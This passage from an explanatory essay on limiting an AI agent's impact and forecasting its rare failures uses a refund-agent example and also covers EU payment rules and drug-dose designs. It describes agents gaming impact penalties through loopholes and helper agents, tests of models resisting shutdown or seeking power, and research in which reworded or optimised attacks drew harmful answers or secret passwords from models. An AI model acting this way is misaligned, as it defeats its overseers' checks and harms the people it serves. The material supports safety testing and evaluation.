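Even a good measure leaves open how much impact to permit. Turner's method gives each plan a score:

score = value − impact / R

R is the permitted impact, or more exactly the rate at which the agent may trade impact for value. It does the same job as λ in reverse, so a small R makes the agent cautious. The operators start with R very small, when doing nothing scores best, and raise it until a useful plan appears. Suppose the agent has three plans:

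| Plan | Value | Impact | Score at R = 0.1 | Score at R = 1 | Score at R = 10 | Score at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 8 | 2 | −12 | 6 | 7.8 | 7.98 |
| Disastrous | 10 | 100 | −990 | −90 | 0 | 9 |

The useful plan beats doing nothing when 8 − 2/R is above zero, which happens once R passes 0.25. The disastrous plan beats the useful one when 10 − 100/R exceeds 8 − 2/R. Its 2 extra points of value must outweigh its 98 extra units of impact divided by R, so R must pass 49. If the operators start at 0.01 and keep doubling R, the agent first chooses the useful plan at 0.32. They could then double R seven more times, to 40.96, and the agent would switch to the disastrous plan on the next doubling.

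Under a plain cap on impact, the agent instead picks the most valuable plan whose impact is within the limit, much as the shop's agent may pay any refund up to 20 euros. The useful plan becomes available at a cap of 2 and the disaster at a cap of 100, a ratio of 50. With Turner's score the ratio is 196, because the agent picks the disaster only if its extra value makes up for its extra impact, and that extra value is small.

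This safety margin depends on the disaster's measured impact being far higher than the useful plan's. If the disaster's measured impact were 3 instead of 100, the agent would choose it once R passed 0.5, so operators who doubled R once from 0.32 would cause the disaster. If it were 2.4, the agent would choose the disaster as soon as R passed 0.24 and would never choose the useful plan. The method doesn't protect against a disaster whose impact is wrongly measured as small.

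The value of a plan also needs an upper limit. An agent that valued the disaster at 1,000 would prefer it once R passed 0.1, well before R was high enough for it to choose the useful plan. With values between 0 and 1, Turner can prove a general margin. If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the reasonable plans differ in value by at least 0.3, then R must at least triple between the first satisfactory plan and the first catastrophe. The proof needs only a few numbers, not a list of every possible plan. But people still have to estimate the tenfold gap, and they can't do that by watching harmless plans alone.

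The operators must also start with R low enough, raise it in small steps and stop in time. A first setting of 50 would produce the disaster immediately. This is Armstrong and Levinstein's objection about the sudden jump, which the proof answers only where the gap in measured impact exists. Stopping may also be hard because a slightly higher R may bring a slightly more valuable plan, and a developer whose competitors are less careful will be tempted to keep going.

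### Learning what a big change is

A commenter in the discussion under *Low impact* questioned the need to define impact. An agent could learn from examples to predict which changes a person would call problematic, and then avoid them. Perhaps the full idea of an important change is too complicated to learn, but the agent can learn what a big change is and use that to predict whether a change is important. If 1% of big changes are important, an agent that has learned this will predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important.

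Even such a crude prediction can be useful. Suppose an important change that nobody catches costs the shop 10,000 euros and a check costs 20 euros. If 1% of big changes are important, checking one prevents an expected loss of 100 euros, so the shop should check every big change, even though 99 checks in 100 will find nothing wrong.

The commenter preferred learning because it has a better record than definitions written by hand, fits existing AI systems more easily, and avoids the search for a clean theory of impact that may not exist. A reply in the same discussion, apparently from Yudkowsky, disputed that this would be safe. People can check only a limited number of actions. In the reply's example, ten checkers each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the agent ranks a catastrophic action 1,000th on its list of worries, nobody will check it that day.

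He also worried that a learned sense of "big" might work on familiar plans and fail on a strange one, especially if the agent is searching for plans that score as small. Neural networks can fail like this, classifying ordinary pictures correctly but going wrong on a carefully chosen pattern of static. The commenter recognised this danger and said the main case to worry about was the change from weak agents with poor plans to smarter agents with cleverer ones. They disagreed about whether people could write a definition that would survive that change any better. Neither had an experiment to settle it, but the failures of the simple definitions above give some support to the commenter.

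### Baselines, loopholes and harmful inaction

All these measures need a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare with the results of an action. Using the world as it was at the start penalises the agent for changes it did not cause, so it may stop people from changing things. Using the world as it would be if the agent had never acted may lead the agent to undo its own useful work. Researchers illustrate this with an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as impact, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward to reduce the penalty.

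Turner and co-authors avoid both problems by measuring impact at each step against what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The drawback is that the agent is not penalized for the delayed effects of its earlier actions. If it has left a tap running, the flood is part of the new baseline, and turning the tap off may count as an impact.

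An agent may also find loopholes. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can reason that the work would happen without it, so each counts its own impact as almost nothing, although together they change a great deal. One agent could create this situation by building its own backup. Attainable utility preservation has a related gap because it measures the agent's own abilities, not those of the people around it. An agent might build a powerful helper while keeping its own abilities constant. Turner describes the aim as an AI with no incentive to catastrophically reduce what *people* can achieve. The method uses the agent's abilities as a proxy for this, and a sufficiently clever agent may be able to reduce what people can achieve without changing its own abilities.

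Doing nothing can be harmful too. If the shop's agent ignores a justified claim, the customer bears the loss, but the penalty is zero because ignoring the claim is the baseline. An agent that stops steering a car at motorway speed could cause a crash. A designer can replace "do nothing" with a safe routine, such as passing the claim to a clerk or pulling over, but must then know what is safe in each setting.

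*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* gives a general reply to such objections: nobody meant impact penalties to solve the whole problem of AI safety. That is fair, but it leaves open when they would help. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom TurnTrout cites in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, thinks they suit a world where people could build an AI able to transform everything, have decided not to, and mainly fear building one by accident. He considers that situation quite unlikely. If people instead want AI to make large changes, a penalty on all large changes also hinders the good ones.

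### Use with language-model agents

Turner's experiments used agents that learn by trial and error in simulations, where software can estimate Q for each goal. An agent built on a language model usually has no such estimates. It may also be able to write to anyone, run any program and call hundreds of tools, so working out what it could still achieve after each action would be a large task. Recent studies of language-model agents by Osogami, Stein and Anthropic measure actions by counting steps, scoring occupations or asking a model to rate the actions. None of these studies subtracts a penalty for changes in what the agent could achieve, and it is unclear whether the gridworld results would apply to language-model agents.

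A more modest use of an impact measure seems closer to practice. Arbital suggests that, even if nobody can simply tell an AI to minimise its impact, a reliable measure could sort a plan's expected effects by size and show operators the largest. The shop's clerk would then see first that a plan includes an email promising money to 30,000 customers. The clerk would judge which effects are good or bad, but the ranking would have to include every large effect, so it could not rely on the agent's own guesses, like the one that went wrong at PocketOS.

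## What a small trial can show about rare failures

Suppose the shop's agent has paid 1,000 refunds of up to 20 euros, and staff have checked them all and found no mistakes. The agent may still get one refund in 2,000 wrong, because at that rate it would complete 1,000 refunds without a mistake about 61% of the time. A clean trial can't rule out failures, but it does limit how frequent they can plausibly be.

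### The rule of three

If the agent gets a share p of refunds wrong, and each refund is independent of the others, the chance that n refunds are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *upper bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence, here 95%. It is the value of p at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So pn must be about 3:

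upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 refunds without an error, the bound is 0.3%, so up to 3,000 refunds in a million could still be wrong. The table applies the rule to the shop's 10,000 refunds a month.

| Clean refunds in the trial | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
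| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Lowering the upper bound on the agent's error rate to a tenth takes ten times as many refunds without a mistake. To show that the agent gets no more than one refund in 10,000 wrong, the shop would need it to handle every refund for three months without a mistake.

The 95% is how often the method works, not how likely this particular agent is to be good. If twenty shops each tried an agent with a failure rate of 0.3% on 1,000 refunds, about one would see no failures. A shop that wants 99% confidence can use 4.6 instead of 3.

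A trial that includes failures also gives a bound. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. If the agent makes one mistake in 1,000 refunds, its true failure rate could still be 0.47%, although it got only 0.1% wrong in the trial. The shop should decide beforehand what counts as a mistake, because staff may otherwise be tempted to explain one away and report a clean record.

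The rule assumes that staff find every mistake. If they check only 200 of the 1,000 refunds, n is 200 and the bound is 1.5%. If they check them all but overlook half of the wrong ones, the bound doubles to 0.6%. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If 400 of the complaints come from one lorryload of broken plates, they are close to one case repeated 400 times, and show little about how the agent handles washing machines. A bound from 20-euro refunds also doesn't apply to 500-euro ones.

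### The chance of missing a fault

The same formula gives the chance that a trial reveals a fault of a known size:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True failure rate | 300 actions | 1,000 actions | 5,000 actions | 30,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 39% | 95% |

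A trial of 5,000 actions has only a 39% chance of revealing a fault that affects one action in 10,000. If engineers see nothing wrong and let the agent take 500,000 actions a day, the fault will cause about 50 failures a day. They would need a trial of 30,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

An average can hide how irregular rare failures are. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million. It averages one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on any particular day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

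Language models pose a further difficulty because they can answer the same request harmlessly thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. The researchers then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Even for the most cautious model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

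These requests were meant to cause trouble, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary complaints about broken plates. But they show that a tester learns little from trying a case once. By the formula behind the rule of three, one correct answer to a complaint is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% on that complaint.

### Watching results as they arrive

The calculations so far assume that the shop fixes the length of the trial and checks the results once, at the end. In practice, staff will keep checking because the shop will want to stop early if refunds are going wrong. Repeated checks cause a problem if staff use a statistical test meant for a single check.

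Suppose staff compare the agent's error rate with the clerks' every evening, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each test covers only that day's refunds, an agent no worse than the clerks has a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in 20 evenings (1 − 0.95²⁰). If each test covers all refunds so far, the tests share data, so the chance grows more slowly. It still reaches about 25% after 20 evenly spaced checks and keeps growing as long as staff keep checking.

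*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how developers at Netflix repeatedly ran the canary system's tests to catch faults early, although the tests were meant for a single look. The resulting false alarms can send developers looking for faults that don't exist and erode their trust in the canary. Testing only once also has drawbacks, because an early test misses small faults and a late one gives large faults time to do harm.

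A *sequential test* accounts from the start for repeated checks of the results. The shop could use a simple version that compares the two agents described earlier, a bad one that gets 5% of refunds wrong and a good one that gets 0.2% wrong. Staff keep a running score that starts at 1. Each wrong refund multiplies the score by 25, because the bad agent is 25 times as likely to make one. Each correct refund multiplies it by 0.952 (95% divided by 99.8%), because the bad agent is slightly less likely to make one. The shop stops the trial if the score reaches 20.

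If the agent is good, the expected value of the score stays at 1 however long the trial runs. The score can therefore reach 20 in at most one trial in twenty, because otherwise its average would be higher than 1. Staff can check the score after every refund without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%. Two wrong refunds among the first 71 are enough to stop the trial. A bad agent has about an 88% chance of making at least two in that span, so the shop would usually catch it long before the 300th refund.

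Netflix's test compares the canary with the old software across the whole range of a measurement, not just the average, because a new release may make the slowest cases much slower without changing the average. In one canary, videos took longer to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug prevented playback on several devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds. According to Lindon and colleagues, the older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

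Checking the results continuously makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the formula for a single look gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points on each side of the measured distribution. The sequential formula that Netflix adopted gives about 8.7, so it needs roughly four times as many observations to reach the same precision. The test also needs a rule for ending when nothing is wrong, and Netflix's version stops once it can rule out any difference large enough to matter.

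Both cases are successes reported by Netflix's own staff, and both faults showed up in a measurement that produced a lot of data within seconds. The shop, with about 14 refunds an hour, would collect evidence far more slowly. Sequential testing helps people notice failures sooner, but it can't reveal a rare failure that hasn't happened yet.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

So far each refund has been either right or wrong. The shop could learn more from the same cases if it knew how close the agent came to getting each one wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this kind of information to forecast failures among far more queries than they test. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, proceed as follows:

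1. For each query in the trial, they estimate the *elicitation probability* p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can ask the same question many times and count the bad answers. For one specific answer, they can calculate p directly from the model's word probabilities.
2. They turn each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
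3. They rank the queries. The highest score among 1,000 queries stands for the top 1/1,000 of all such queries, the next for the top 2/1,000, and so on. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log(share) = a × score + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in wider use. This gives the forecast score Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a. The corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−Q)).

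For a simpler calculation with two points instead of ten, suppose the worst query has p = 0.001 at n = 100 and p = 0.01 at n = 1,000. The line through these points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. At n = 10,000, log n is 9.21, so Q = −(9.21 − 15.58) / (−5.68) = −1.12, which means p is about 0.046.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
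| 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Observed |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | Observed |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 | Forecast |

Writing the observed probabilities as powers of ten, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², gives a quick check of the last two rows. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, so the next values are 10^(−1.33) and 10^(−0.89). If p instead rose tenfold each time, it would reach 0.1 and then 1, so the worst query in 100,000 would be certain to cause a failure.

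The line is a reasonable assumption. In *extreme value theory*, the statistics of floods and other extremes, the largest values from many different sources tend towards one of three general patterns. Jones and colleagues chose the *Gumbel* pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls along a straight line at the highest scores. They argue for it partly by analogy, which gives a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it fits. A language model's errors fall in a regular way with more training, and searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation.

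The worst of n actual queries will exceed the forecast, Q(n), about 63% of the time, because Q(n) is defined as the score that one query in n exceeds on average.

The shop could apply the method by replaying each complaint many times in a simulation, where no money moves. If the agent wrongly grants a claim in 3 replays out of 1,000, that claim has p = 0.003, even if the agent refused it in live use. The shop would learn from near misses that a count of mistakes leaves out. But replaying 1,000 complaints 1,000 times each takes a million runs, and a person or a program has to judge every result.

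The shop may be more concerned about the chance of any wrong refund than about the worst single complaint. Ten thousand complaints, each with p = 0.0001, together have a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong refund, although none of them looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues call this chance the *aggregate risk* and forecast it from the same line and the probabilities they have already measured.

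### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries, far more than a normal trial would contain, to extract harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 of these queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

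The paper gives a better figure for one setting, where 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. In the worst-query tests, the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average, because most of them were tiny. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the simpler method.

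Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew many answers per query and looked for a key term anywhere in each answer. They were most interested in cases where no query in the trial produced the term more than half the time but one in the larger set did, and the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

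Another set of tests is closer to the behaviour of agents. Jones and colleagues wrote 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding being shut down, and copying the model or important information elsewhere. One question asked whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown or accept it. They put the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under about 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company gives a model for its own use. They wanted to forecast how likely the model was to choose the bad option under the worst of these prompts.

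The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no system prompt in the trial had made the bad option the more likely choice, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18. The advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. They also note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended situations. For example, an agent that picks "accept the shutdown" from a list might still try to prevent a shutdown when it has the tools to do so.

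All of these tests drew the trial and the larger set from the same source. In real use, queries can change after the trial, because people who want to misuse a model learn from their failures and companies put it to new uses. The tests also extrapolated at most a thousandfold, whereas developers may need to go from thousands of test queries to billions of real ones.

### Why forecasts run high, and when they fail

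Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. This works as long as the deeper water continues the pattern. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses how far off the forecasts tend to be when the pattern continues, and what happens when it does not.

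Even if the true pattern is a straight line, the forecast is too high on average. Chance scatter in the ten highest scores tends to make the fitted line too flat, and a flatter line reaches a share of 1/n at a higher score. The error grows as the forecast extends further beyond the trial. In the worked example, if the true probability at 100,000 queries is 0.13, forecasts from the ten highest scores among 1,000 queries would centre on about 0.24, by Schwarzer and Niekum's figures. Their theory closely matched the results of a million simulated trials.

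This helps explain why only 34% of the worst-query forecasts were too low, when an unbiased method would be too low about half the time. Forecasting too high is the safer error, although the shop might keep a good agent on a low cap for longer than necessary. The tail may also curve, which would put the forecast even further above the truth if very high scores become scarce faster than the line implies, but may make it too low if they become scarce more slowly.

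The dangerous case is a rare type of query that the trial happens to miss. Let ε be the share of queries of that type, m the number in the trial and N the number in wider use. The chance that the trial contains none of them while wider use contains at least one is about:

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

Suppose one complaint in 5,000 comes with a skilfully forged receipt. A trial of 1,000 complaints has an 82% chance of including no such receipt, while 100,000 complaints would include about 20. If the trial included none, the shop would fit its line, and so its forecast, only to honest customers and ordinary cheats. Replaying the same complaints would not help, because none of them has a skilfully forged receipt.

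Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced this problem in two small experiments. In one, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained attack strings that a program had optimised against the model, and the rest were ordinary attempts to get the password. Each trial had 44 prompts and usually contained no optimised attacks, while the larger set had 891 prompts and usually contained a few. The forecasts based on the original model were far below the true risk.

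The researchers then trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They penalised it for forecast errors and blocked changes that would have made the forecast more accurate by making the model less safe. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell about 60-fold, and the model became far less likely to reveal a password, even under the worst attack. Training it directly not to reveal passwords made it about equally safe but changed its ordinary behaviour more than 100 times as much.

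In the other experiment, a program had to cross a small grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. Training the program for predictable failures reduced the loss on the worst layout to less than a third of its original value. Training directly for good performance initially improved the forecasts by about as much, but after the researchers added a simple statistical correction to both, the program trained for predictable failures had about half the forecast error of the other.

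These results are promising but narrow. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the forecast error fell by a factor of only 1.4 on average across just three runs, partly because the original forecasts were already better. The training data also contained examples of the optimised attacks, which means the researchers already knew which rare type to include. The shop could use such training against forged receipts once it had examples to show the agent, but not against a form of cheating that nobody had thought of.

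### Making rare failures common enough to count

Instead of extending a line from mild cases to severe ones, testers can make a model fail more often on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Angell and colleagues apply it by *steering* a model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal signals to make harmful answers more likely. They collect answers from the steered model and weight each harmful one by how much less likely it was from the original:

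estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ (probability from original / probability from steered), summed over the harmful answers

Here k is the total number of answers. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely to come from the steered model as from the unsteered one. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. Without steering, 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure at that rate. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from plain repetition using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

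They also used the method to test how much wording matters. They had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without optimizing the rewrites to get harmful answers. Some rewrites changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the chance from about one in a million to 19%. If a refund agent is as sensitive to wording, thousands of successful replays of one version of a complaint don't show that other versions are safe, so the shop has to vary the wording too.

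Using 30% of the rewritten requests, the researchers closely predicted how likely the rest were to include a request above a given level of risk. However, they split the rewrites at random, so both groups contained versions of the same original requests, which made this an easier test than one on new requests.

In a forum post, Pernice and Aranguri describe a method that blends a model with a less safe version of itself. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. Suppose a blend that is 50% original complies 10% of the time, and one that is 70% original complies 1% of the time. The rate falls tenfold for every 20 percentage points, so the forecast for the original model is about 0.03%. On Qwen 3 4B, the method separated requests that sometimes succeeded from those that never did in 100,000 attempts. It matched plain repetition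 with up to 30 times fewer attempts, and outperformed importance sampling. The method needs a less safe version of the model, and it relies on an observed trend that may not hold elsewhere.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and describes the field as still in its infancy. Its researchers used 8 million generated texts to study properties that they estimate would appear once in a hundred trillion texts. Angell and colleagues point out that those experiments measured how readable a small story-writing model's texts were, not whether a model caused harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) explores another way of sampling rare outputs.

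Schwarzer and Niekum note that importance sampling produces many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable if each one does real harm. The shop would therefore have to run a deliberately careless refund agent in a simulation, without access to real money. The method can also miss any kind of failure that the altered model doesn't produce.

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a shop that rents its model from a developer usually doesn't have. They tested it only on single questions and answers. They explain how to extend it to longer exchanges, but this requires a simulated user to supply the replies. For the refund agent, the simulated customers would have to argue, send another photograph and try again the next day.

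## Setting and raising the limit from observed results

A trial with no failures gives the shop an upper bound on how often its agent fails. To turn that bound into a cap on refunds, the shop must also decide how much it can afford to lose in a month. Payment regulators, cancer researchers and engineers have rules for similar problems that the shop can borrow from.

### A limit from a loss budget

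Suppose every refund were as large as the cap and the agent failed as often as the trial results allow. Setting the expected monthly loss equal to the bearable loss gives the limit:

limit = B / (V × u)

Here B is the loss the shop can bear each month, V is the number of refunds each month, and u is the upper bound on the failure rate.

Suppose the shop can afford to lose 5,000 euros a month, and its agent has paid 1,000 refunds without a mistake. By the rule of three, u is 0.3%. Of 10,000 refunds a month, up to 30 could be wrong, so the limit is 5,000 / 30, or about 167 euros. Any refund above that is "big" and goes to a clerk. If the agent had made one mistake in the 1,000 refunds, u would be 0.47% and the limit would be about 106 euros, more than a third lower.

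The shop can also start from the cap it wants and work out how many clean refunds it needs:

clean refunds needed = 3 × V × limit / B

| Cap | Clean refunds needed | Time to collect them at 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 euros | 120 | 9 hours |
| 100 euros | 600 | 2 days |
| 500 euros | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 2,000 euros | 12,000 | 5 weeks |

The waiting time depends only on the size of the cap relative to the budget, not on how busy the shop is. With twice as many complaints, the shop would need twice as many clean refunds but would collect them twice as fast.

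These waits look short because the formula assumes that the agent fails as often on large refunds as on small ones, which could make the limit far too high. The formula also makes two cautious assumptions, that every refund is at the cap and that every wrong refund is a total loss. But if all 1,000 clean refunds were for 20 euros or less, it would still give a limit of 167 euros, even though nobody had seen the agent handle a refund above 20 euros. Larger refunds may attract more cheating, in which case losses grow faster than refund size, with a scaling exponent above 1.

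The shop should therefore treat 167 euros as the highest cap its budget could support, not as proof that the agent is reliable up to that amount. Each new band of refunds, such as 20 to 100 euros or 100 to 500, needs its own trial, and only refunds within that band count toward it. If 950 of the 1,000 clean refunds were below 20 euros and 50 were above, the upper bound for refunds above 20 euros is 6%, not 0.3%.

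The bands also share one budget. If the shop divides its 5,000 euros equally among four bands, each gets 1,250 euros and each wait is four times as long. At a cap of 2,000 euros, the shop would need almost five months of clean refunds.

The formula limits the loss in an average month, and some months will be worse. After 12,000 clean refunds, the agent could still get an average of 2.5 refunds a month wrong. At that rate, with a cap of 2,000 euros, the shop could lose 10,000 euros or more in about one month out of nine. With a cap of 167 euros and an average of 30 wrong refunds a month, the shop would almost never lose that much, because that would take 60 wrong refunds in one month. A shop that could not survive a bad month should use a smaller B for large refunds.

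### Starting a new band without evidence

A trial in a new band can itself cost more than the shop can bear. At the start the shop has no results in that band, so u is 100%. It can use the same formula to find how many refunds to allow:

refunds allowed = B / (limit × u)

For refunds of up to 500 euros, this gives 5,000 / 500, or 10 refunds in the first month. Even if all 10 are wrong, the shop stays within its budget. If staff check them and find no mistakes, u falls and the shop can allow more refunds the next month.

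| Month | Clean refunds so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Refunds allowed this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 26% | 38 |
| 3 | 48 | 6.1% | 165 |
| 4 | 213 | 1.4% | 716 |
| 5 | 929 | 0.32% | 3,106 |
| 6 | 4,035 | 0.07% | 10,000 |

The number of refunds allowed roughly quadruples each month, and the band reaches full volume in the sixth month. If the agent made one mistake in the first 48 refunds, the bound would be 9.5% instead of 6.1%, and the shop would allow 105 refunds in the third month instead of 165.

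If the shop fixes the schedule in advance and stops expanding at the first mistake, repeated checks don't raise the chance of a wrong conclusion, even though they usually do. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is too high for one of the later months. The agent can reach that month only by first working without a mistake for long enough to rule out that failure rate, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This guarantee no longer holds if the shop keeps expanding after a mistake.

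The schedule also depends on staff finding every wrong refund before the next month begins. If they discovered a forged receipt only after ten weeks, they would be too late to stop two expansions.

### The European rule for online payments

EU law already uses a measured failure rate to decide how large a payment can go through without the usual identity check. When someone pays online, their bank or other payment provider must normally apply *strong customer authentication*, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from their phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets providers skip this step for low-risk payments if the amount is below a threshold and the provider's fraud rate is low enough for that threshold. The provider must also check each payment as it happens and find no warning sign, such as unusual spending, malware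 or a suspicious location.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the thresholds:

| Largest payment without strong authentication | Highest fraud rate for card payments | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

As in the loss-budget formula, a provider with less fraud may let larger payments through. If the rule followed the formula exactly, the amount times the fraud rate would be the same in every row. For card payments, the products are 13, 15 and 5 cents. The first two rows are close to the formula, but the last is much stricter. A product of 13 cents would allow a fraud rate of 0.026% on 500 euros, while the rule allows only 0.01%.

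*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the regulation, defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the provider later recovers the money, so a provider with weak checks can't lower its fraud rate through good debt collection.

The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, confirmed in answer to a query that the calculation includes both payments that went through strong authentication and those that skipped it. A provider may therefore have little fraud because it authenticates most payments, and then use that record to justify authenticating fewer. The shop would make the same mistake if clerks approved most refunds and it concluded from the low overall error rate that the agent could work alone. The shop should count only refunds that no clerk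 approved.

Measuring fraud by value creates another gap. Consult Hyperion's *psd2 risk and reward* (2017), a consultancy's comment on the draft rules, points out that a provider could have many small frauds and still qualify. For example, a provider that handles 100 million euros in card payments over 90 days can have 130,000 euros of fraud and still use the 100-euro threshold. That total could be 65 frauds of 2,000 euros or 6,500 frauds of 20 euros.

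The rule also uses the observed error rate without allowing for chance. This matters little for a bank with millions of payments. But the shop's agent has made 1,000 refunds without an error, so its observed rate is zero and it would immediately qualify for the highest threshold. A small organisation that copies the rule should replace the observed rate with an upper bound on the true rate.

A provider can also lose the exemption. Under the draft that Consult Hyperion described, this happened when its fraud rate was too high for two quarters in a row. Waiting for a second bad quarter avoids punishing providers for what may be bad luck, but it also allows up to six months of excess fraud before the limit drops.

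The thresholds may change because the EU is replacing its payments law. The agreed text from the Council of the EU still allows for an exemption for low-risk payments, but its articles on exemptions set no amounts or fraud rates. The EBA must draft new standards within a year of the law's entry into force, including the conditions for low risk and the way to calculate fraud rates. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, and most of the law will apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

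### Raising the dose in drug trials

In an early trial of a cancer drug, doctors look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. They give a low dose to a few patients, watch for side effects severe enough to limit the dose, and then decide what dose to give the next group. One widely used set of rules for this decision is the Bayesian optimal interval design, or *BOIN*. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration recognised the design as fit for this purpose in 2021.

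Doctors and statisticians first agree on a target rate φ (the Greek letter phi), such as 30% of patients with severe side effects. They also choose a lower rate φ₁, at which the dose is probably too weak, and a higher rate φ₂, at which it is too toxic. By default these are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target. Two formulas then give the boundaries:

raise the dose at or below: log[(1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))]

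lower the dose above: log[(1 − φ) / (1 − φ₂)] / log[φ₂(1 − φ) / (φ(1 − φ₂))]

For a target of 30%, φ₁ is 18% and φ₂ is 42%, which gives boundaries of 23.6% and 35.8%. At the lower boundary, the observed results are equally likely whether the true rate is 18% or 30%. Below it, the results fit 18% better, so the next patients get a higher dose. The upper boundary separates 30% from 42% in the same way, and above it the next patients get a lower dose. Between the boundaries, the next patients get the same dose.

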